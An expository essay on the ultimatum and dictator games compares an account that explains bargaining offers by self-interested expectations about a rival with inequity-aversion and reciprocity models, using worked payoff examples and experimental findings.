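# Explaining bargaining offers by expectations about a rival instead of a taste for fairness

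## The ultimatum game and the offers that need explaining

The ultimatum game is a two-player bargaining game that economists and psychologists use to study how people divide money. One player, the proposer, offers a split of a fixed sum (the pie). If the other player, the responder, accepts, both collect their shares. If the responder refuses, which is called using the veto, both get nothing. In the standard version, the players are anonymous to each other and the proposer makes a single offer, with no haggling.

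People who play for real money tend to offer 40 or 50 percent of the pie, and many responders refuse offers of 10 or 20 percent even though refusing costs them money. The usual explanation is a fairness preference, a willingness to give up some of one's own payoff for a more equal or more justly reached result. In 1999 Burnell, Evans and Yao argued instead for an expectation account, which explains offers by the proposer's beliefs about others and assumes the proposer cares only about its own payoff. In their account the beliefs are about a rival, a real or imagined competitor whose presence could make the proposer lose the deal. The resulting offers are bimodal, meaning that they cluster at two values, one large and one small, with few or none between. Whether this supports the account depends on what people actually offer and on what a self-interested player should do in this game, which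 is less obvious than it seems.

### Equilibria of the game

Take a pie of 100 in whole units. The proposer offers x and keeps 100 − x. Suppose that both players care only about their own money, and that each knows this about the other. A responder who faces an offer of 1 is choosing between 1 and 0, and takes the 1. The same holds for every larger offer. The proposer can work this out in advance, so it offers 1 and keeps 99. Henrich (2000) gives the prediction for $20 in one-dollar steps: the proposer offers $1, keeps $19, and the responder accepts. (An offer of zero leaves the responder indifferent, so there is a second solution in which the proposer offers nothing and the responder accepts that too. Little hangs on the difference.)

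Game theorists call this outcome the subgame-perfect equilibrium. A best reply is the choice with the highest expected payoff, given what the player expects others to do. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies in which every player's choice is a best reply at every point of the game, including points never reached. Those unreached points matter here because a responder's strategy includes an answer to every offer from 0 to 100, and the proposer makes only one offer.

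Without that clause the prediction no longer follows. A Nash equilibrium requires only that neither player could gain by changing strategy while the other's stays fixed. Suppose the responder plans to accept 40 or more and refuse anything less. The proposer's best reply is to offer exactly 40. Given that offer, no other plan would get the responder more than 40, and the intention to refuse 39 loses the responder no money because 39 is never offered. So 60–40 is a Nash equilibrium. The same argument works for any other number, so every division of the pie is an equilibrium outcome in this sense, as Güth and Kocher (2013) point out in *More than thirty years of ultimatum bargaining experiments*. Subgame perfection rules out the empty threat, because a responder who cared only about money would accept 39 if it were offered.

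Güth and Kocher argue that refusals are a bigger problem for game theory than equal splits. An equal split is a Nash equilibrium outcome, as is every other split. But once a positive offer has been made, refusing it is not a best reply for anyone who wants only money, and Güth and Kocher do not think that noise, mistakes or confusion can explain the refusals.

### The proposer's problem

Responders differ, and the proposer does not know which one it has drawn. Call the smallest offer that a given responder would accept that responder's minimum acceptable offer. The proposer cannot see it, so what guides its choice is the acceptance curve: the probability p(x), as the proposer sees it, that each possible offer x succeeds. If every responder accepts everything at or above some minimum, p(x) is the share of responders, in the proposer's estimate, whose minimum is x or lower. A self-interested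 proposer then chooses x to maximise

(100 − x) · p(x).

Raising the offer from x to x + 1 costs the proposer one unit if the responder would have accepted x anyway, so the expected loss is p(x). It gains the proposer 99 − x if the extra unit turns a refusal into an acceptance, which happens with probability p(x + 1) − p(x). The proposer should keep raising the offer while the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. The subgame-perfect prediction is the special case where p(x) equals 1 for every positive offer, so raising the offer above 1 gains nothing.

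Other beliefs lead to very different offers. Suppose the proposer thinks that minimum acceptable offers are spread evenly between 0 and 50, so that p(x) = x/50 up to the equal split. An offer of 10 earns 18 on average, an offer of 25 earns 37.5, an offer of 40 earns 48 and an offer of 50 earns 50. This proposer offers half the pie with no concern for fairness, and would do so even if the belief were false.

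*Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis of ultimatum games and related experiments, assumes that a risk-neutral proposer (one who cares only about the average payoff) with correct beliefs will offer the responders' average minimum acceptable offer. This can be badly wrong unless all responders have the same minimum. In the same example, the average minimum is 25, and an offer of 25 loses half the deals.

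Lumpy beliefs about responders have different effects from smooth ones. If a proposer dividing 100 believes that a share q of responders will accept any positive offer and that the rest want at least 40, an offer of 1 earns 99q on average and an offer of 40 earns 60 for certain. The offer of 1 is better if q is above roughly 0.61, and the offer of 40 is better if q is below that. Offers from 2 to 39 are never best, because they give away more than an offer of 1 and no additional responders accept them. Selfish proposers whose guesses about q fall slightly to either side of 0.61 would therefore offer either 1 or 40, so expectations alone can produce two clusters of offers.

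### What people offer

Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze ran the first ultimatum experiment and published it in 1982. The money for it, 1,000 German marks, came from a September 1977 workshop of game theorists and social psychologists. In his survey with Kocher, Güth recalls that people in earlier experiments had divided rewards fairly when the other side had no say, and that he wondered whether they would still do so in the simplest kind of strategic interaction. He also wanted to avoid having subjects bargain face to face, because attraction, acquaintance and trust could affect the results.

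The amounts to be divided ranged from 4 to 10 marks. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) reports that proposers offered 36.7 percent on average and that one responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4. In a second, mostly forgotten part of the 1982 study, the proposer sorted two stacks of chips, worth different amounts to the two players, into two bundles. The responder picked a bundle and the proposer got the other. Players could reach equal earnings with or without wasting money, so the design could show whether they cared only about equality or also about efficiency.

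The average offer changed only a little in later experiments. Oosterbeek and colleagues collected 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries, and found a mean offer of 40.4 percent and a mean refusal rate of 16.2 percent. The 96 results in *Social preferences across different populations* average 41.5 percent, with study averages between 25 and 56.8 percent. In Oosterbeek and colleagues' regression, going from the smallest pie in their data to the largest, measured against national income per head, lowers the predicted offer by less than six percentage points.

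The most common offer is half the pie. Güth and Kocher call this extremely robust, but they link it to the pie usually being a windfall. When Güth and Reinhard Tietz auctioned off the two roles, proposers paid about twice as much for theirs as responders did, equal splits nearly vanished, and offers fell to around a third. Offers also bunch at round numbers, as one would expect if people divide the money in their heads.

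As for refusals, responders almost always accept offers of 40 to 50 percent, by Güth and Kocher's account, and acceptance drops quickly towards zero for offers below 20 percent. Given refusal rates like these, a proposer makes the most money by offering either about 40 percent or half. That is the typical pattern and there are large departures from it. The textbook unit CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students?* sets out the acceptance rates of Kenyan farmers and American students, taken from an experiment that Joseph Henrich and colleagues published in 2006. Multiplying each rate by what the proposer would keep gives the expected payoffs:

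| Offer (% of pie) | Farmers who accept | Proposer's expected payoff | Students who accept | Proposer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 | 60% | 54 |
| 20 | 10% | 8 | 65% | 52 |
| 30 | 52% | 36.4 | 85% | 59.5 |
| 40 | 96% | 57.6 | 90% | 54 |
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 100% | 50 |

The best offer was 40 among the farmers and 30 among the students, and each was also the most common offer in its group. About half of the farmers offered 40. So a proposer in either group who had no interest in fairness but correctly guessed their neighbours' reactions could have made the typical offer.

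The fit is looser than that suggests. The students' expected payoffs hardly change between offers of 10 and 40, so a student proposer lost little by missing the best offer, and the students' choices are weak evidence that they were aiming for it. About a fifth of the student proposers offered nothing, and no student accepted such an offer.

There are two reasons to be cautious about a measured acceptance curve. First, Oosterbeek and colleagues found refusal rates about 13 percentage points higher in studies that asked responders to state their minimum acceptable offer before seeing the actual one. Second, acceptance doesn't always rise with the offer. In Papua New Guinea, responders commonly refused offers of more than half. CORE Econ suggests they may have done so because they disliked inequality even in their own favour, or because a large gift creates a debt that is hard to repay.

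### Where the two clusters are

The dictator game is the ultimatum game without the veto, so the other player receives whatever the proposer, now called the dictator, leaves. The acceptance curve is flat at 1, even for an offer of zero, and a dictator who wants only money gives nothing.

Across 144 results in *Social preferences across different populations*, dictators give an average of 25.3 percent of the pie, some 16 points below the average ultimatum offer in the same collection. Few dictators give close to the 25.3 percent average. Roughly a third give nothing and roughly a fifth give exactly half, so the distribution has a peak at each end of the range from zero to the equal split. "Bimodal" describes it only loosely, because the two peaks together hold a little over half of the dictators, and much of the remainder falls in between.

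Offers in the standard ultimatum game mostly cluster near the equal split, between about 40 and 50 percent, with a thinner tail of low offers and usually no second peak at the bottom. The American students are an exception, with a cluster at zero and a most common offer of 30 percent. Averages alone can't establish this pattern, because if two thirds of proposers offered 50 percent and one third offered 20, the mean would still be 40. Oosterbeek and colleagues warn that they had no information on the spread of offers, because papers usually leave it out. The evidence for a single main cluster comes from experiments that report the whole distribution.

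The clear human example of two clusters of offers comes from the dictator game, where nobody can reject the offer, so beliefs about acceptance cannot explain why some dictators give half and others give nothing. In the ultimatum game, where those beliefs do matter, most proposers are in the upper cluster. Any theory in which self-interest and expectations produce two clusters therefore has to explain why nearly everyone's expectations favour the large offer, or name the conditions under which a substantial lower cluster should appear.

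### Three claims about fairness

Discussions of the ultimatum game often conflate three claims: that proposers are fair, that responders punish unfairness, and that proposers expect to be punished. Oosterbeek and colleagues report a common interpretation that proposers act partly from a taste for fairness and partly from worry that a small offer will be rejected. Güth and Kocher write that proposers either care about fairness themselves or know that responders will refuse unfair offers. Both accounts separate proposers' tastes from their beliefs, which matters because, in practice, one of the three claims can be true when another is false.

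The farmers' refusals are good evidence that responders in that village experiment punished low offers, but not evidence about what the proposers wanted. A selfish proposer who knows that the responders are fair-minded will offer 40 to the farmers in the table, because it correctly expects them to punish unfairness. A person who would give anyone half the pie, even someone who couldn't refuse the offer, is fair and doesn't need to expect punishment. The students who offered zero seem to have been neither fair nor expecting punishment, even though responders were going to punish them.

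CORE Econ adds a reason for caution about reading the farmers' offers as selfish. Proposers and responders were drawn at random from the same population. If the responders disliked inequality enough to give up money to avoid it, the proposers probably disliked it too, and some of the offers of 40 may have come from inequity aversion (a distaste for unequal payoffs) without any calculation about what responders would accept. Selfish and inequity-averse proposers make the same offer as long as responders can veto it and behave as expected. Their offers would differ if the veto were removed, or if the proposer learned that this particular responder would accept 10.

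## Offers as best replies to an expected rival

According to the abstract of *The Ultimatum Game* (Burnell, Evans and Yao, 1999), game theory predicts individual behaviour poorly in the ultimatum game unless people gain something from fairness or "have expectations about some wider game". The paper leaves fairness out of its model and includes "(potential) rivalry in transactions" instead.

According to the abstract, the resulting offers are either large or small, with none in between, which is consistent with the experimental evidence. The abstract also attributes the same distribution in dictator games to expectations, which is surprising because a dictator has no deal to lose. The journal's subject codes include private information and expectations, so the proposer presumably doesn't know something that determines whether an offer will succeed.

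### Who the rival is

The abstract does not identify the rival. A natural reading is that the rival is an outsider who might take the deal away by making the responder a better offer. "Rivalry in transactions" sounds like commercial competition, and the paper also came out as a working paper by Evans, Burnell and Yao (1999) from the New Zealand Institute for the Study of Competition and Regulation. This is weak evidence for an outside competitor.

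Rotemberg (2006), in *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, points the other way. He starts from a formula that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999, in which player i, who gets x_i while the other player gets x_j, has the utility

x_i − α · max(0, x_j − x_i) − β · max(0, x_i − x_j).

The parameter α measures how much a player minds having less than the other, and β measures how much a player minds having more. Rotemberg reports that Burnell and colleagues use these preferences with β set to zero, so their players are envious when behind but do not mind being ahead. On this description, the rival is the responder, who competes with the proposer to end up with more.

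A responder like this has a definite minimum acceptable offer. With a pie of 100, accepting an offer y below 50 leaves the responder behind by 100 − 2y, so accepting is worth y − α(100 − 2y). Refusing leaves both players with nothing and is worth 0. The responder therefore accepts when y is at least

100α / (1 + 2α).

A responder with α = 0 accepts any offer. The minimum acceptable offer is 25 for α = 0.5, about 33 for α = 1 and 40 for α = 2, and it approaches 50 without reaching it as α grows. The proposer is ahead at every offer below 50, so it feels no envy and cares only about its own money. Expectations therefore still explain the proposer's choice, which depends on how envious it thinks the responder is.

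*The role of envy in ultimatum games* (Kirchsteiger, 1994) had already used envy to explain offers. In its model, each player's utility falls as the other's payoff rises, though neither is so envious as to prefer no deal to an equal split. In equilibrium, the proposer offers just enough to make the responder indifferent between accepting and refusing, which is always more than zero. If the proposer knew the responder's envy exactly, there would be no refusals. Kirchsteiger suggests that envy is private information and that proposers therefore sometimes underestimate it and offer too little, but he does not solve that version of the game.

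The choice of rival affects what "without fairness" can mean. Kirchsteiger distinguishes envy from fairness because an envious person objects to inequality only when it is to their own disadvantage. The distinction is reasonable, but an envious responder who vetoes an offer of 20 still gives up 20 to replace an 80–20 split with an equal one (nothing each), and a fairness preference here means a willingness to pay for a more equal result. If the rival is the responder, then the proposer in the model has no taste for fairness, but the responder still has a one-sided version of it. An outside competitor needs no such taste, since it only wants the deal for itself.

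*Isomorphic Strategy Spaces in Game Theory* (Gagen, 2013) lists rivalry, envy and fairness as separate explanations that economists have proposed, so these terms need not mean the same thing in this literature.

### An example with a possible competitor

This example is not Burnell and colleagues' own model, and it uses an outside competitor because that makes the arithmetic easiest. The pie is 100. The proposer believes that a rival will also bid for the responder's agreement with probability q, and that the rival's bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 50. The proposer wins the deal if its offer at least matches the rival's bid. If there is no rival, any offer succeeds, including zero.

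An offer of 0 succeeds only if there is no rival, so it earns 100(1 − q) on average. An offer of 20 succeeds in the same cases, because no rival bids below 40, but it leaves the proposer with 80 instead of 100. Raising the offer from 0 to any amount up to 40 therefore only reduces what the proposer keeps. Offers above 40 beat some rivals, and an offer of 50 beats all of them and earns 50 for certain.

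For an offer x between 40 and 50, the expected payoff is

(100 − x) · [1 − q + q(x − 40)/10].

When q is above 0.2, this expected payoff rises with x up to x = 50, so a proposer who competes does best to offer 50. When q is below 0.2, no offer in that range earns more than 60, while an offer of 0 earns at least 80. The best offer is therefore either 0 or 50, and 50 is better when q is above 0.5. The table gives the rounded expected payoffs for three values of q.

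| Offer | q = 0.3 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| 20 | 56 | 40 | 24 |
| 40 | 42 | 30 | 18 |
| 45 | 46.8 | 41.3 | 35.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A proposer with q = 0.49 offers nothing, while one with q = 0.51 offers half. Their beliefs hardly differ, but an observer who saw only their offers might well think the first proposer greedy and the second fair. If a population of proposers has values of q spread evenly from 0 to 1, half of them offer 0 and half offer 50, so the average offer is 25 even though nobody offers that amount.

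Offers form two clusters only if proposers' beliefs fall on both sides of the switching point. If every proposer's q lies between 0.6 and 0.8, they all offer 50, and the example produces the single cluster of the ordinary ultimatum pattern.

The switching point also depends on attitudes to risk, because an offer of 50 is safe while an offer of 0 is a gamble. Suppose the proposer values money by its square root, a standard way to represent risk aversion. Then an offer of 0 is worth 10(1 − q) and one of 50 about 7.07, so the proposer switches to offering 50 at about q = 0.29. A cautious proposer can therefore offer half even when it thinks a rival is unlikely.

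### When the gap closes

The gap depends on the assumption that a rival, if there is one, bids between 40 and 50. Suppose instead that the rival's bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Now every extra unit beats a few more rivals, and the expected payoff from an offer x is

(100 − x) · [1 − q + qx/100].

Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives a best offer of 100 − 50/q when q is above 0.5, and the best offer is 0 for lower values. The best offer rises from 0 without a jump as q passes 0.5, reaching about 17 at q = 0.6, about 33 at q = 0.75 and about 44 at q = 0.9. If q again varies evenly from 0 to 1, half of the proposers still offer 0, but 28 percent offer between 10 and 40, compared with none in the first example.

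Widening the range of bids in steps shows how the gap disappears:

| Possible rival bids | How the best offer changes as q rises |
|---|---|
| 40 to 50 | 0, then straight to 50 at q = 0.5 |
| 25 to 50 | 0, then straight to 50 at q = 0.5 |
| 10 to 50 | 0, then a jump to about 32 at q = 0.46, then a climb to 50 at q = 0.8 |
| 0 to 50 | 0 until q = 0.33, then a smooth climb to 50 at q = 1 |
| 0 to 100 | 0 until q = 0.5, then a smooth climb to 50 at q = 1 |

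So the gap remains even with a fair amount of uncertainty about the bid. In these examples, it disappears if the proposer thinks rivals are as likely to bid low as high. For the gap to remain, the proposer needs to believe something like "either nobody else wants this deal, or somebody wants it a lot". That might be a sensible belief about some markets, but a self-interested proposer need not hold it.

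The responder reading does better here because the gap can remain even when envy is spread evenly among the envious responders. Suppose that a share 1 − q of responders feel no envy and that the others have values of α spread evenly between 0 and 2. Their minimum acceptable offers then run from 0 to 40, but not evenly. As α goes from 0 to 1, the minimum rises from 0 to 33, and as α goes from 1 to 2, it rises only from 33 to 40. Half of the envious responders therefore have minimums between 33 and 40.

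The expected payoff from an offer y is now

(100 − y) · [1 − q + qy/(200 − 4y)].

This curve is convex, so its highest point is always at one end of the range. At q = 0.4, offers of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 earn 60, 56.3, 53.3, 52.5 and 60. The best offer is 0 when q is below 0.4 and 40 when q is above it. Offers in between are never best, although each increase would win over a few more responders. The result holds for any upper limit on α, though the switching point changes. Rotemberg does not describe the proof in Burnell and colleagues' paper, so this is only one way the preferences he reports could lead to large and small offers with a gap between them.

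The gap still depends on how envy is distributed. If half of the envious responders have α below 0.5, and the rest become rarer at the right rate as α rises, their minimums are spread evenly from 0 to 50. This matches the belief in the fourth row of the table, so the gap disappears.

Rotemberg objects instead that envy has to be very strong to produce an equal split. If the proposer knows the responder's envy, α, it offers exactly the responder's minimum, which is below half unless α is infinite. If responders differ, a selfish proposer who raises an offer from 49 to 50 out of 100 loses 1 when the responder would have accepted 49, and gains 50 when the responder would have refused 49 but accepts 50. The raise is therefore worthwhile only if about 2 percent of responders have their minimum in that last unit. If about as many have their minimum in each unit down to a third of the pie, then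 about a third of responders would refuse an offer of a third.

Such people would give up 33 to take 67 away from someone who has more than they do. Rotemberg thinks that a society with many of them would be lawless. He accepts that responders refuse low offers at roughly these rates, but he doubts that inequality alone makes them do so. In his own model, responders get angry when an offer shows that the proposer is selfish.

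Some evidence supports combining a selfish proposer with a hostile responder. In *Ultimatum Bargaining Behavior in Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States*, Costa-Gomes and Zauner fitted a model of social preferences to experiments that Alvin Roth and colleagues published in 1991. On average, responders in all four countries disliked the proposer's earnings. Proposers in Israel and Japan behaved like people maximising their own expected payoff, as an expectation account predicts. Pure self-interest does not describe proposers in Slovenia and the United States, because they also disliked the responder's earnings.

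### A laboratory without a competitor

One objection to the outsider reading is that an ultimatum experiment has no outside competitor. A proposer who accepts this has q = 0 and should offer nothing, or the smallest unit. Read literally, the example therefore predicts the textbook result, but people in these experiments don't play it.

The responder reading avoids this problem, because the responder is actually present and can veto the offer. But neither reading, taken literally, gives a dictator any reason to be generous, since even in the envy version a player with β = 0 doesn't mind being ahead. Yet according to the abstract, the predicted distribution appears in the dictator game.

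The remaining explanation is people's experience of bargaining outside the laboratory. They rarely bargain with a partner who has nowhere else to go and whom they will never meet again. A trader who tries to keep nearly everything loses customers to competitors, and someone known for greed has trouble finding partners later. People may learn from this which offers are safe and bring the lesson into the laboratory, where nothing corrects it before the first offer. On this view, q measures how strongly the situation resembles one where greed lost them a deal. The veto makes the resemblance strong, so most ultimatum proposers are above the switching point. Without the veto, the resemblance is weaker and some people fall below the switching point, so offers form two clusters.

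This explanation is coherent, and parts of it have independent support. In *Rationality and Emotions in Ultimatum Bargaining*, Zamir (2000) argues from four experiments he was involved in that self-interest is clearly visible in the behaviour of both proposers and responders, if rationality is understood broadly enough. Kirchsteiger describes an experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues in which most dictators acted purely selfishly when even the experimenter could not observe what each one gave. Hiding their choices should have this effect if dictators give because they half expect consequences, but also if they like to look fair, so the result doesn't show whether they give because of an expectation or a taste for a good reputation.

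One difficulty is how large the imagined consequences must be. Rotemberg mentions the possibility that dictators fear someone will find them out and punish them. For a selfish dictator to give away 50 out of 100 for this reason, the chance of discovery multiplied by the punishment must be at least 50. If the chance is one in a hundred, the punishment must be equivalent to losing at least 5,000, or fifty times the pie. A dictator might give out of habit without making this calculation, but then the gift is no longer a best reply to the dictator's beliefs about this game.

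The dictator data don't have much of a gap either, because nearly half of dictators fall outside the two peaks, mostly in the range the model predicts will be empty. Variation in q can't fill that range when beliefs about bids are concentrated. Spreading out the beliefs would fill it, but would also remove the prediction that made the model distinctive. The two peaks by themselves are also weak evidence for the model, since some models of inequity aversion produce them too.

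### What would make the reply testable

A deeper problem with the wider-game reply is that it can explain any offer. For any offer x below 100, a proposer who is certain that offers below x will fail and that offers of x or more will succeed does best by offering exactly x. Every such offer is therefore the selfish choice under some belief, and any distribution of these offers can be fitted perfectly by some distribution of beliefs. Someone who infers the beliefs from the offers can't then use those beliefs to explain the offers.

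The most direct remedy is to measure beliefs separately. An experimenter can ask proposers how likely they think each offer is to succeed, and pay them for accuracy. Their answers imply a best offer, which can be compared with the actual one. A risk-neutral proposer who reports that an offer of 10 is 90 percent likely to succeed and then offers 50 is giving up 31 units on average, and expectations about the responder cannot explain that. A defender could still say that the question fails to capture the wider game the proposer is playing. But that game would then have to affect offers without affecting what people expect to happen, and it is hard to see how that would be an expectation account.

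A second way to constrain the explanation is to change the payoffs while holding a person's beliefs fixed. Suppose, in the first worked example, that the proposer receives 20 if the deal fails. An offer of 0 now earns 100(1 − q) + 20q, and the switching point moves from q = 0.5 to q = 0.625. Proposers with q between those values should lower their offers from 50 to 0, and none should offer 30. Refitting the beliefs after the change would remove this prediction.

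Researchers also need to be able to specify the wider game before they see the offers. If people learn their q from competition in daily life, those who trade in crowded markets should offer more than those who deal with captive partners. An older experiment suggests that this prediction may not hold. In 1963 Lawrence Fouraker and Sidney Siegel published results for a game with the same strategic structure as the ultimatum game but with a market story around it. By Kirchsteiger's account, play was close to the selfish equilibrium, in which responders still get something, and proposers got nearly three times as much as responders. If people's expectations about rivals come from the marketplace, a market story should bring rivals to mind and raise offers. This story may have brought to mind a market with a single seller and a single buyer, but the reply becomes untestable if its defenders can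 choose the market after they know the result. Experiments that put a real competitor into the game avoid this problem because everyone knows who the rival is.

A proposer who brings in a belief about outside competitors should gradually drop it as rounds pass and none appears, and offers should fall. *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game* (2018) summarises two findings that go against this. Judith Avrahami and colleagues had people play repeatedly with changing partners and saw them converge quickly on the equal share. A metastudy by David Cooper and Glenn Dutcher found that acceptance of low offers declined with experience. These findings count against the idea that proposers imagine an outside competitor, but less so against the idea that they expect the responder to act as a rival, because proposers who expect refusals keep meeting them. It is still odd that responders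 grow tougher, because if their refusals were a habit from settings where toughness helps, practice in a game where it doesn't should weaken the habit.

Even after practice, proposers don't always make the offer that would earn them the most given how often responders refuse. Rotemberg points to experiments in which refusals were so common that lower offers earned proposers less on average. A selfish proposer would have offered an equal split, yet some kept offering less after playing several times. In most of the ultimatum experiments that Henrich and colleagues ran in small-scale societies, by contrast, the offer that would have earned the most was below both the average offer and the equal split.

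Rotemberg explains the low offers by proposing that some proposers enjoy the gamble. An expectation account could include this, but then both belief and appetite for risk could be adjusted for each proposer, and each would need a separate measure.

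## Offers as the expression of a taste for fairness

A dictator who gives away half the pie may dislike being far ahead, since the gift is hard to explain by what the dictator expects other people to do. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, built the best-known model of this dislike. It uses the utility introduced earlier: a player's own money, minus α for every unit by which they are behind, or minus β for every unit by which they are ahead. By Rotemberg's account, Burnell and colleagues set β to zero, but Fehr and Schmidt let players feel guilt (β) at being ahead as well as envy (α) at being behind. They assume that β lies between 0 and 1 and never exceeds α. In support, they cite a 1989 study in which George Loewenstein, Leigh Thompson and Max Bazerman had people rank divisions of money between themselves and someone else. People strongly disliked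 having less than the other person, and many also disliked having more, though less strongly.

A player with β = 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. With β = 1, the player would be willing to throw away a dollar to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find implausible. They put no upper limit on α. Someone with α = 4 would pay a dollar to reduce a richer player's payoff by $1.25. The model also allows for people who care only about money, for whom both parameters are zero.

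### From tastes to offers and refusals

For a pie of size M, an envious responder's minimum acceptable offer is αM/(1 + 2α), which is a third of the pie when α = 1. If the offer y is above half, the responder feels guilt instead of envy, and accepting is worth y − β(2y − M). This is positive whenever β is below 1, so a responder in this model never refuses half or more.

A dictator who gives y, up to half the pie, keeps M − y and is ahead by M − 2y. The dictator's utility is

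(M − y) − β(M − 2y) = (1 − β)M − (1 − 2β)y.

Each unit the dictator gives away shrinks the lead by 2, which relieves 2β of guilt. This relief outweighs the lost unit only if β is above 0.5, so the dictator gives nothing when β is below 0.5 and half the pie when it is above. With a pie of 100 and β = 0.25, gifts of 0, 25 and 50 are worth 75, 62.5 and 50 to the dictator. With β = 0.6, they are worth 40, 45 and 50.

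So inequity aversion also produces two clusters, even without a rival or a veto. A dictator with β of 0.49 gives nothing and one with β of 0.51 gives half, though their tastes are nearly the same. In the example with an outside rival, a small difference in beliefs had the same effect, for a similar mathematical reason: the best choice is always at one end of the range. Bimodal offers are therefore not evidence for one view over the other. Under the expectation account, a person moves from one cluster to the other when their beliefs about what others will do change, whereas a dictator's beliefs don't affect the choice in Fehr and Schmidt's model.

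If the responder can again veto the offer, a proposer with β above 0.5 still offers half. A proposer with a lower β wants to keep as much as the responder will allow, and has to guess how much that is. This is the same problem a proposer faces in an expectation account, with some guilt added to the payoff, and the two are identical if β is zero. On the fairness view, expectations matter but can't be the whole explanation, because some people would give without them and because some responders have to be willing to refuse.

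### A population with mixed tastes

Fehr and Schmidt illustrate the model with an invented population. Among responders, 30 percent have α = 0 and accept anything, 30 percent have α = 0.5 and want a quarter, 30 percent have α = 1 and want a third, and 10 percent have α = 4 and want four ninths. A selfish proposer who knows these shares earns 45 on average by offering a quarter of 100, 60 by offering a third and 55.6 by offering four ninths, and so offers a third. Proposers with more guilt offer more:

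| Share of players | β | Offer when the responder can refuse | Gift as dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | a third | nothing |
| 30% | 0.25 | four ninths | nothing |
| 40% | 0.6 | half | half |

The best argument for the model is that it produces different behavior in the two games without changing anyone's tastes. Ultimatum offers gather between a third and a half, while dictators split into two groups. The average ultimatum offer is 43 percent and the average dictator gift is 20 percent, compared with 41.5 and 25.3 percent in the experiments collected in *Social preferences across different populations*.

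There is also evidence that proposers offer more than self-interest requires. *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game* cites a 2002 study by Lin and Sunder in which 60 percent of proposers offered more than the amount that would have earned them the most. Risk aversion could explain some of these offers, since a higher offer is safer, but the model predicts them without assuming risk aversion.

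However, the model predicts the distribution of gifts less well than the average. According to the table, 60 percent of dictators should give nothing and 40 percent should give half. In an experiment that Robert Forsythe and colleagues published in 1994, about 20 percent gave nothing, 20 percent gave half and 60 percent gave something in between. James Andreoni and John Miller found a distribution closer to the model's, with 40 percent giving nothing, 40 percent giving half and 20 percent in between. Fehr and Schmidt accept that the data clearly refute the prediction that no one gives an amount between nothing and half.

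### Bringing back the gifts in between

Their repair is to let guilt grow faster than the lead. They don't commit themselves to a formula, but a simple one shows how this works. Add a squared term with weight b to the dictator's utility:

(M − y) − β(M − 2y) − b(M − 2y)²/M.

Giving one more unit still costs 1, but it now relieves 2β + 4b(M − 2y)/M of guilt, which is more when the lead is larger. The dictator stops giving when this relief falls to 1, leaving a lead of M(1 − 2β)/(4b). With a pie of 100 and both β and b at 0.25, the dictator gives 25 and keeps a lead of 50. People with β of 0.5 or more still give half, and people with little guilt of either kind still give nothing. A population can therefore have peaks at nothing and at half, with many people in between.

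The model has to keep the linear term. If guilt depended only on the square of the lead, a very small lead would cause almost no guilt, so nobody would give exactly half. Fehr and Schmidt make the same criticism of a similar model by Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels.

Another way to predict gifts between zero and half is to assume that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) does this by valuing money by its logarithm, because its model would otherwise also predict only gifts of zero or half. The dictator's last dollars are then worth less than the other player's first ones.

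The linear model wrongly ruled out intermediate gifts. The curved model can fit any distribution of gifts from nothing to half if we can choose β and b freely for each person, so no such distribution can refute it. Allowing a wider range of beliefs about rival bids made the expectation account similarly hard to refute.

### Intentions

In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, only the final amounts matter, so a responder offered 20 out of 100 should give the same answer whether a person or a machine chose the offer. Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest tested this in *Preferences, Intentions, and Expectations* (2007) on a representative sample of Dutch adults dividing 10 euros. A proposer picked one of eight splits for 324 responders, and a computer picked one at random for another 255. All the responders stated in advance which splits they would accept.

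When the computer chose, 19.1 percent of responders accepted every possible split, compared with 5.2 percent when a person chose. With the computer, 16.3 percent insisted on at least 45 percent of the pie, compared with 27.1 percent with a person. So some refusals respond to the proposer's conduct, but many people refuse a bad split even when no person chose it. Bellemare and colleagues estimate that, averaged over the population, dislike of the outcome matters more than the perceived intention. They also found that responders refused low offers more often when they had thought such offers unlikely, so expectations matter for responders too.

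Fehr and Schmidt knew of an earlier experiment by Sally Blount with a similar result. They reply that α may stand for a dislike of inequality, a wish to punish bad intentions, or both, and that it need only stay the same across games in which people choose for themselves. This is reasonable, but it makes α a summary of how people behave in that kind of situation rather than a taste for equality.

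An experiment by Kagel and Wolfe, which Rotemberg describes, is harder for the model to explain. When a responder refused an offer, a third person received a payment, so the responder could end up with less than that person. Responders who dislike having less than others should refuse less often as the payment grows, but the refusal rate did not depend significantly on its size.

Matthew Rabin's 1993 model makes a player's utility depend on intentions. By Rotemberg's account, a player's kindness is the amount they give the other player minus the midpoint between the most and the least they could have given, so an offer of 20 out of 100 has a kindness of −30. Each player's utility is their own money plus the product of their own kindness and the kindness they expect to receive. Because the product of two negative numbers is positive, being unkind to someone unkind adds to a player's utility.

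Rabin's version covers only two-player games in which both players move at once, so it doesn't apply directly to the ultimatum game. Later extensions do, but Rotemberg points out that they yield even splits only if players care only about reciprocity and not about their own money.

### Altruism that depends on the other player

In David Levine's 1998 model, a player's utility still includes the other player's money, but the weight on it depends on how altruistic that other player seems. A low offer suggests that the proposer is selfish or spiteful, so the responder cares less about the proposer's income or even wants to reduce it. To fit the ultimatum data, however, Levine has to assume a great deal of spite toward people who have done nothing wrong. Rotemberg calculates that 72 percent of Levine's population would pay more than 25 cents to make a stranger lose a dollar, and that 20 percent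 would pay over 95 cents. In experiments by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, by contrast, 73 percent of people gave up 100 units so that someone else could gain 400. According to Fehr and Schmidt, Levine's model also can't explain why people give anything in dictator games.

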